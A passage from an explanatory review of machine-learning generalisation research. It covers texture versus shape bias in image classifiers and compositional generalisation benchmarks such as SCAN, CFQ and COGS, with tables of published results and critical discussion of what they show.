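They also measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, how well the models located objects in the PASCAL VOC dataset, and errors on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. Higher is better in the first two columns of results below, and lower is better in the last.

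| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

In separate distortion tests, which included noise and reduced contrast, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet beat the ordinary one on almost everything except blur. The researchers suggest that the paintings contained a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. On ImageNet-C, it also did worse than the ordinary network on out-of-focus images (an error of 88.8, against 74.7), changes in brightness, and JPEG compression.

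The paper's subtitle is "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", but the table supports this only weakly. The network with a shape bias of 81% did no better than the ordinary one at object detection or, on average, on damaged images, although its lower accuracy on clean photographs put it at a disadvantage on the damaged ones. The gains came from training on both datasets, possibly because the images were more varied.

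### Cropping and other changes to the training images

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, labelled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. In one dataset, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so both tasks were equally solvable in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, a different way of combining information across an image, made little difference to its shape bias, which was 23.2% with convolutions and 20.2% with attention.

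Data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images to make them more varied, had a much larger effect. In standard ImageNet training, a program cuts out a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The piece may show an elephant's flank but not its outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and by 5 to 9 percentage points in three other networks.

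They then returned to random crops and added further changes one after another. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it, and all figures are percentages. ImageNet-Sketch is a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
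| Usual random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| With crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| With stronger changes and longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The network classified images by shape more often than by texture, though it had never trained on a repainted photograph. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 points. This is consistent with texture being useful on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds with similar shapes. A network probably needs the coat to tell some of them apart. Accuracy on sketches rose mainly with the first group of changes, then barely moved while shape bias went from 36% to 62%. A higher shape bias therefore did not always help, even on images that contain little besides shape.

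### Shape information in texture-biased networks

A network that classifies a cat-shaped image with elephant texture as an elephant may still encode the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their internal activations to predict either the shape or the texture category of each cue-conflict image. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%.

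In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier named the shape correctly for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, it was correct for 66.2% on shape and 80.9% on texture. Both networks usually answer by texture, so much of the shape information in these layers doesn't affect the answer. Shape accuracy fell in the later layers of both networks, which suggests that some of this information is lost just before the output.

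Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found something similar with a different method. They retrained a small CNN, originally trained on ordinary photographs, on repainted images. They changed only its normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift the network's features, and left the filters that compute those features unchanged. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. The original network seems to have had useful shape features but given them little weight.

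These results count against the strongest claim about texture bias, that the networks never represent shape, but they don't show that the networks represent shape as people do. A linear classifier could identify many of these shapes from a few distinctive pieces of contour, such as an ear or a wheel, even if the network didn't represent the whole outline.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the original finding itself. They make three objections to the cue-conflict images and procedure:

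- Style transfer copies more than texture. It also brings over colour and pieces of contour.
- The texture fills the whole image, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from all over the image will therefore receive more evidence for the texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

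One of the original control experiments gives some support to the second objection. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. They took 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images, this time by choosing from a list of words. The table gives the accuracy of people and models on the altered images as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

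| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture in the images, and almost three quarters when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks also did better with only shape left than with only texture left.

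The comparison between the two columns is not entirely fair, because the shuffle is a stronger edit than smoothing and should reduce accuracy more. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Comparing people and networks on the same edit avoids this problem. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depended on fine texture more than people did. The gap between people and the network was even larger for local shape.

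Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew the lines of an 8 × 8 grid on unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on these and 6.9% on shuffled ones, so roughly half of the loss occurred with the lines alone. The rest of the loss is evidence that the network needs contours longer than one piece. A network that only counted small patches, like a BagNet, should have scored much higher on the shuffled photographs.

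Conflict tests and removal tests also measure different things. In the two-cue example from the background section, the best in-distribution predictor follows the spurious cue whenever the cues disagree, so a conflict test would show complete reliance on it. Removing that cue would lower the predictor's accuracy only from 90% to 80%, because it would fall back on the intended cue. A small loss from smoothing is therefore compatible with a strong preference for texture. The large loss from shuffling is more informative, because removing the intended cue would not lower the example predictor's accuracy at all. ResNet-50 evidently relies on shape far more than that predictor relies on the intended cue.

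Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local patterns with an object's overall shape, and counted a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a contour. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would be texture under that definition. Older CNNs seem to have depended heavily on local patterns, including short contours, and "texture" seems too narrow a name for them.

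### Problems with the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that ResNet-50 doesn't rely strongly on texture, but argue that the suppression method doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original cue-conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they couldn't recognise some of the textures.

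Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so a model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues found this when they trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then trained a classifier on its features. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. But its answers matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2%, against 13.5%), while matches with the texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

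Kim and colleagues also object that the usual scoring considers only a few categories, although the networks choose among 1,000. With all 1,000 available, the CNNs they tested named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. These low scores show how much the images differ from those the networks were trained on, but they don't reverse the original result, since the networks still named the texture about five times as often as the shape.

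Their replacement test has 6,000 images that show shape or texture in as pure a form as possible. The shapes come from categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and the textures from categories such as strawberries. For each cue they calculate a sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_N}\right)$$

Here *r* is the correct label's rank among all the network's labels for an image, and *N* is the number of images. An image adds 1 to the sum if the correct label comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

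A value of 0.49 means that the network recognises the two kinds of cue about equally well in this test. The original experiment measured something slightly different, which was whether the network classifies images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. A network that recognises both cues on their own could still classify those images by texture.

### Does more shape bias make networks more robust?

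Training on repainted photographs raised shape bias and, when combined with ordinary photographs, reduced errors on damaged images. This doesn't show that the increased shape bias caused the reduction in errors. To separate the two effects, Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on edge maps, which keep an object's contours but contain no texture. They used a small ResNet and 20 ImageNet categories. Every network except the ordinary one trained first on the images listed below and then on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs.

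| Training images | Answers matching shape, of 100 | Answers matching texture, of 100 | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps chose the shape more than four times as often as the ordinary network but did slightly worse on damaged images. The most robust network chose the shape for only 22 of the 100 images. Robustness depended mainly on repainting, regardless of how repainting affected shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps by making the training images more varied, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

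*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, and shape bias didn't predict performance across all the types of shifted data. It was moderately linked to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, which makes sense because those images lack the usual textures.

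Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite relation when they compared 16 architectures. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy also had a higher shape bias. The two results are compatible because a better architecture may extract more of every cue, whereas with the architecture fixed, a higher shape bias often comes from training that makes texture less useful. Neither correlation shows that changing a network's shape bias would change its accuracy.

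Whether a shape bias helps also depends on the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard CNN with a version whose filters cover a wider area, which makes it rely more on shape. They retrained only the last layer of each on several small datasets. The shape-biased network was 3.1 points more accurate than the standard one on sketches and 2.1 points more accurate on silhouettes, but on dog breeds it scored 45.0%, compared with 71.5% for the standard network. Texture is arguably part of the intended solution for telling similar breeds apart, even though it is a shortcut for recognising a sketched dog.

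### Newer kinds of model

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Training seems to affect their sensitivity to shape at least as much as architecture does, although they are often described as more sensitive to shape than CNNs. Burgert and colleagues found in 2025 that the standard vision transformer, ViT, had almost the same profile as a ResNet-50 with modern training. Swin, a transformer that combines information over gradually larger areas, was less affected when local shape was disrupted. Kim and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that Swin was more sensitive to shape than ViT.

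CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people in the suppression test. With local shape disrupted, it kept 75.8% of its accuracy, compared with 76.3% for people. On cue-conflict images, however, a larger version of CLIP had a shape bias of only about 60%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports, from a test on smaller images, that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifts them towards shape.

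Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often use CLIP to process the image. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked such models to choose an image's category from a list and measured shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. These are well above the original ResNet-50's 22% and well below people's 96%. The vision-language models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may differ.

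Gavrikov and colleagues could also move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, without much change in accuracy, by asking it to attend to texture or to shape. The model's weights stayed the same, so it must have had access to both cues and used them differently depending on the request. An ordinary image classifier takes no text instructions, so changing its shape bias requires retraining at least part of it.

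According to Gavrikov and colleagues, generative classifiers were the only models known at the time to match the human shape bias. These classifiers compare how well an image generator can account for a picture under each possible label, then choose the label that fits best. Their shape bias may be high because a generator has to account for the whole picture, whereas an ordinary classifier can ignore everything except the cues that separate its categories.

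## New combinations of familiar parts

In a recombination test, researchers train a network on examples that contain every part it will need but leave out certain combinations of those parts, then test it on the missing combinations. Each missing combination has a single right label, unlike an image that combines the familiar shape of a cat with the familiar texture of an elephant's skin.

In machine learning, compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. The idea comes from an argument about the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity in 1988, and Fodor and others argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they lack it.

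### Navigation commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) give the example of a person who learns the made-up verb "to dax" and can immediately carry out "dax twice". To test whether networks can do this, they built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
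| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The commands use only 13 words, and a few rules are enough to interpret all of them. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 versions, from scratch and without pretraining, in each of these tests:

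| Commands left out of training | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network got about 93% of the test commands right after training on just 4% of the commands. But the test commands in that split closely resembled the training commands, and the other splits removed that resemblance.

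In the second test, a network might have to carry out "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. To check whether the networks were failing only because they stopped too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions. The best model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping early explained much but not all of the failure.

The network probably did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because it had practice in using the action LTURN within longer sequences. In both tests it saw the command on its own many times, but LTURN also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

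The network's internal activations also set "jump" apart. Lake and Baroni took the network's final state after reading a command and looked for the training commands with the most similar states. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The three nearest commands were:

| | "run" | "jump" | "run twice" | "jump twice" |
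|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | look (0.73) | run (0.15) | look twice (0.72) | walk and walk (0.19) |
| Second | walk (0.65) | walk (0.13) | run twice and look opposite right thrice (0.65) | run and walk (0.16) |
| Third | walk after run (0.55) | turn right (0.12) | run twice and run right twice (0.64) | walk opposite right and walk (0.12) |

The nearest neighbours of "jump" in the network's representations were "run" and "walk", but both were very far from it. The network had apparently not learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "run", which would explain why it failed to apply "twice" to "jump".

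Adding examples closed most of the gap. The best network for this test scored 38.3% after training on eight longer commands with "jump", 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. A learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples for each new verb. Even with "turn left", where the network succeeded, a typical run handled "jump right and turn left twice" but got the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong.

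### Measuring how new a combination is

Lake and Baroni chose by hand which combinations to leave out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (*Measuring Compositional Generalization*, 2019) proposed a way to calculate how different the combinations in two datasets are. They generated a dataset called Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a database query.

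Keysers and colleagues call the rules that generate a question its atoms, and combinations of those rules its compounds. "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" contain the same atoms as "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" but different compounds. If *p* is the share of an atom or compound in the training set and *q* its share in the test set, the two divergences are

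$$D_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.5}\, q_k^{0.5}, \qquad D_{\text{compound}} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}$$

Both are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Because the exponent on *p* in the second formula is small, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. Suppose there are only two compounds, which make up 10% and 90% of the test set. If their shares in training are 90% and 10%, the compound divergence is about 0.15. If the second compound never occurs in training, the divergence is about 0.87.

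A search algorithm then split the questions to make the compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues did the same for SCAN. They tested a recurrent network (an LSTM) and two versions of the Transformer, the architecture of BERT and most later language models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, highest divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, highest divergence |
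|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The CFQ networks had about 96,000 training questions, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation. Across many splits of CFQ, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell as divergence rose for architectures designed for compositional generalisation. A common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best system ignored "female" when asked about a "female Spanish film producer".

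### New words and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. A network must write the meaning of each sentence in a logical notation. "A cat smiled" becomes "cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)", which means that there is a cat and that it smiled. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

COGS has 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen are lexical: a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it had not occurred before. The other three are structural, which means the sentence structure itself is new.

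| Kind | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: from subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Lexical: from active to passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Structural: modifier moves to the subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Structural: deeper nesting | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

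All the networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences. On the new combinations, a Transformer averaged 35%, and two kinds of LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. Scores varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. Accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero.

The networks had usually seen the key word only once in training. With 100 such examples instead of one, accuracy on the lexical cases improved significantly, much as it had for "jump". Adding examples this way doesn't apply to the structural cases, and making the Transformer five times larger didn't help with them. Kim and Linzen concluded that these networks find it harder to combine structures than to put words into new places. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) goes further and describes the lexical cases as little more than filling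 in fixed templates.

### Training time and output format

Part of the failure came from how researchers had trained the networks. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the loss on ordinary validation sentences no longer improved. Csordás and colleagues (2021) trained for longer and encoded word positions differently, which raised the overall score on new combinations from 35% to 81%. BERT's accuracy on HANS also kept rising after its ordinary test score had levelled off.

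However, the improvement was entirely on lexical cases. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that the model of Csordás and colleagues scored 95% on the lexical cases and still 0% on all three structural ones. A model that fails every structural case can score at most 86% overall, so this model's 81% is close to that limit.

Wu and colleagues suspected the output format. Networks trained on COGS write each variable as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and a number. In the training outputs, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, does so only 4,279 times, so training strongly favors writing "x" even where a name belongs. They deleted the "x" and the underscore, which add nothing to the meaning. A Transformer's accuracy at using names as objects, when it had seen those names only in isolation, rose from 62.4% to 81.1%.

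The variable numbers cause another problem. Deeper nesting makes a sentence longer, so its logical form contains numbers that the network never saw in training. Wu and colleagues joined training sentences together to create long examples without deeper nesting. After this change, both kinds of network did better on the nesting cases than any published model had.

Kim and Linzen had judged unfamiliar numbers to be a minor issue, because only 0.5% of the nesting errors were right in everything except the numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the network had ended its output too early. The two findings are compatible because joined sentences give a network practice with long outputs as well as with high numbers. They also show that length was a much bigger obstacle than nesting.

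Errors on modified subjects, as in "the cake on the table burned", were harder to fix. In the COGS training data, such modifiers occur only in objects, which come late in the sentence and so have high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted "um" at random places, so that modifiers also occurred with low position numbers. Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 20.5% for the Transformer and from 0% to 8.7% for the LSTM.

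Wu and colleagues then built a revised dataset, ReCOGS, with random variable numbers and a scoring method that accepts any consistent numbering. On sentences with modified subjects, the Transformer scored 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4%. Overall performance rose when they restored the original numbering. The networks had evidently relied on the match between a word's position and its variable number, so the old format had made COGS harder in some ways and easier in others.

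### Is the test fair?

The task may also be to blame. A network trained on examples with modifiers only in objects could reasonably learn a rule that restricts them to objects. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, noting that real languages often treat subjects and objects differently.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reviews this dispute. Geiger and colleagues (2019) proposed that a training set is fair if it shows every operation applied to every kind of input the test requires. A learner could then solve the test just by storing these pairs in a look-up table. By this standard the lexical cases of COGS, unlike the structural ones, are fair, because all simple noun phrases have the same logical form.

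Jabbar and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the test of modified subjects is not well posed. They pointed out that the test becomes easy once the training data includes some of its structures, and that pretrained models, whose earlier training data included such structures, pass it easily. Moisio and colleagues replied that this only shows that some cases are harder than others. People can understand a long, unfamiliar kind of subject the first time they read it, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network.

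The comparison with people supports the test less than it seems to, because readers of English have met many kinds of subject, while a COGS network starts from nothing and sees only two, names and simple phrases such as "the cat". Its training data are equally consistent with a language that bans modified subjects. A score of 0% therefore shows that the network did not generalise as people would, but it is weak evidence that the network cannot combine structures. Lake and Baroni similarly concede that a network may have no evidence for treating "jump" as a verb like "walk".

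### Variety in the training data

If the networks lack evidence that two things belong to the same category, more varied examples of the category should help. Patel and colleagues (2022) added more verbs to SCAN's training data, and Moisio and colleagues report that Transformers then became almost perfect on the "jump" test.

Moisio and colleagues extend the idea from words to structures. They define type diversity as the number of different ways a given type of phrase is built in the training data. "A cat" and "the mouse" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" as another. COGS has hundreds of nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, which could explain why networks did worse on its structural cases.

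Their first test re-examined an experiment in which Wu and colleagues added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. The Transformer's accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases rose from 0% to 24.7%, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the new variable numbers. If that explanation was correct, adding the phrases to subjects alone should work just as well, because the missing low numbers occur in subjects.

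| Training data | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% |
| New phrase type in subjects and objects | 32.0% |
| New phrase type in subjects only | 0.2% |

The subjects-only result counts strongly against the explanation based on numbers. A better explanation is that a network needs to see the new phrases and the prepositional phrases in the same position, after the verb, to learn that they are interchangeable. It can then infer that prepositional phrases may also go wherever the new phrases go. However, the 32.0% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points.

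Moisio and colleagues next rewrote COGS in a slightly different notation and added kinds of variety one at a time. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, but 60% more sentences | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone... | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | ...saw a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8% |
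| Adjectives | A big dog... | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | ...a small mouse that walked. | 55.4% |
| Plurals | Big dogs... | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | ...that will walk. | 73.3% |
| Two artificial phrase types | Big dogs a1 a bone... | 92.4% |

The first row shows the effect of adding more data of the same kind. Accuracy was 2.1% without the extra sentences, so they didn't help. Adding tenses is another useful control, because it makes the data more varied without introducing any new kind of noun phrase. It raised accuracy by only four points, well within the variation between runs.

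The last step is less convincing than the others. The artificial phrases consist of a made-up word followed by a noun phrase, and their logical form has the same structure as that of a prepositional phrase, so a network could treat "a1" almost like another preposition. The increase from 1.7% to about 70% is better evidence because the phrases used there differ more from the ones in the test.

In a later experiment, Moisio and colleagues built 120 SCAN training sets of roughly equal size, with different numbers of made-up verbs, verb phrases and larger patterns. Accuracy on a held-out item rose from 0–3% when the training set had little variety of that item's type to 60–90% when it had a lot. The pattern was about the same for words and structures, which is good evidence against the view that structures are inherently harder for Transformers than words.

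The results were weaker on SLOG, which is related to COGS but has more kinds of new structure. Extra variety and a simpler notation together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Some cases improved greatly, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Just reordering the output terms also had a large effect on some cases, so Wu and colleagues were right that format matters.

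These findings also cast doubt on compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as divergence rose, but when Moisio and colleagues added variety to the SCAN training sets, both divergence and accuracy rose. The results differ because the two groups increased divergence in different ways, which the formula does not distinguish. Keysers and colleagues took combinations needed for the test out of the training set, while Moisio and colleagues added combinations that were never used in the test but made the categories easier to learn.

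### Larger models and other training methods

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2018 that networks might learn to extract rules if they trained on many small tasks governed by similar rules. In 2023 they reported that this approach, called meta-learning, had produced human-like systematic generalisation in a network. Meta-learning doesn't work in every case, though. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, an earlier meta-learning method by Conklin and colleagues (2021) scored 88% on the lexical cases of COGS and 0% on the structural ones.

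Pretraining and size have helped more on some tests than on others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open language models with seven to eight billion parameters, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and the training made the better ones more likely. In the version shown here, an answer earned a reward only if it was exactly right. Scores are percentages.

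| Model | SCAN, longer outputs | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, highest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| with reinforcement learning | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 78.7 |
| with reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 80.5 |

Both models scored around 80% on CFQ, compared with less than 20% for the networks of 2019. But on longer SCAN outputs, only Qwen with reinforcement learning beat the best small recurrent network of 2018, which scored 20.8%, and the margin was just two points. Both models, with or without reinforcement learning, did worse on "turn left" than the best network of 2018. The 2018 figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of 180 versions. The models are small by current standards, and the study can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.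 A larger network also won't necessarily use what it has learned. Moisio and colleagues cite work by Redhardt and colleagues (2026), among others, as showing that a network can represent the parts of a task separately and still fail to combine them.

The gains from reinforcement learning were modest and seem to come mostly from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. On the SCAN length test, a fine-tuned model answered 11.0% of questions correctly with a single attempt, while models trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.6% and 23.9%. With ten attempts at each question, the fine-tuned model got at least one right 23.8% of the time, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did so 23.8% to 24.4% of the time.

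*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) found that large language models struggled to turn new combinations of familiar questions into database queries. For example, one question asks for the person who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is a parent of Malia Obama. The models had seen the two halves separately. The F1 score fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then 0.09 as the test questions differed more from the examples used in prompts or fine-tuning. Even when the input contained all the parts needed, the score never exceeded 0.57 on the easiest dataset, so some of the difficulty may lie in writing the queries at all rather than in combining their parts.

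### Shapes and colours in new pairs

The effect of variety also appears in image models. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 networks to name two properties of an image, such as its shape and colour. If each property has *n* possible values, there are *n*² combinations. They trained each network on only *k* combinations for each value and tested it on the rest.

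When digit and colour each had three values, and each value appeared in two combinations, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs, but their accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78% on new pairs. Uselis and colleagues then limited each value to a single combination and gave the networks up to four times as many images. Accuracy on new pairs remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

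That experiment was bound to fail, however many images it used. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can classify the shapes by colour alone, and adding more red squares would not teach it to separate shape from colour. The experiments that varied how many combinations appeared in training are more informative. Accuracy on new combinations rose steadily as training covered more of them, even when the total number of images stayed the same. When training covered at least three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

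Pretrained networks such as CLIP did better than those trained from scratch, but they also improved when trained on more varied combinations. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers deliberately used the test images to choose the best point in training, so that the networks would score as well as possible.

### Are these failures shortcuts?

Word overlap is a clear case of a shortcut. Researchers could state the rule in advance, it gave the right label for most of the relevant training examples, and it predicted which wrong answer a model would give on HANS. Failures on new combinations meet these three criteria to very different degrees.

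The image networks' failures most closely resemble shortcut learning. A network that names shapes by their colour relies on a spurious correlation, just as a language model that relies on word overlap does. Like the network that sorted stars and moons by their location, it has no training example that would correct it.

Modified subjects in COGS also fit the shortcut explanation well. In every training sentence, only objects have modifiers, although English allows subjects to have them too. Wu and colleagues examined the outputs of ordinary networks and found none that put the modifier where a modified subject requires it. The COGS training set contains no counterexamples to this pattern, whereas MNLI contains a few hundred counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, from which larger pretrained models could learn.

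A shortcut explains only part of the failure on longer outputs. Stopping at a familiar length is a shortcut because it works on all the training data and fails on the test, but the best SCAN network was still wrong about 40% of the time when it was forced to continue. On CFQ and another set of database questions, Fu and Liu found that the wrong answers of fine-tuned models contained more three-symbol fragments common in the training outputs than the wrong answers of models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that fine-tuned models have a more general tendency to copy familiar pieces, though comparing only wrong answers can't show that copying caused the mistakes.

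The "jump" result fits the shortcut explanation least well. Nobody has identified a cue that leads the network to a particular wrong answer for "jump twice". The network learned what "jump" means on its own and what "twice" does to other verbs, but not that "jump" is a verb. This is a gap in what it learned rather than a misleading rule, and changing a cue in the test commands would not reveal it.

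## Test sets collected under different conditions

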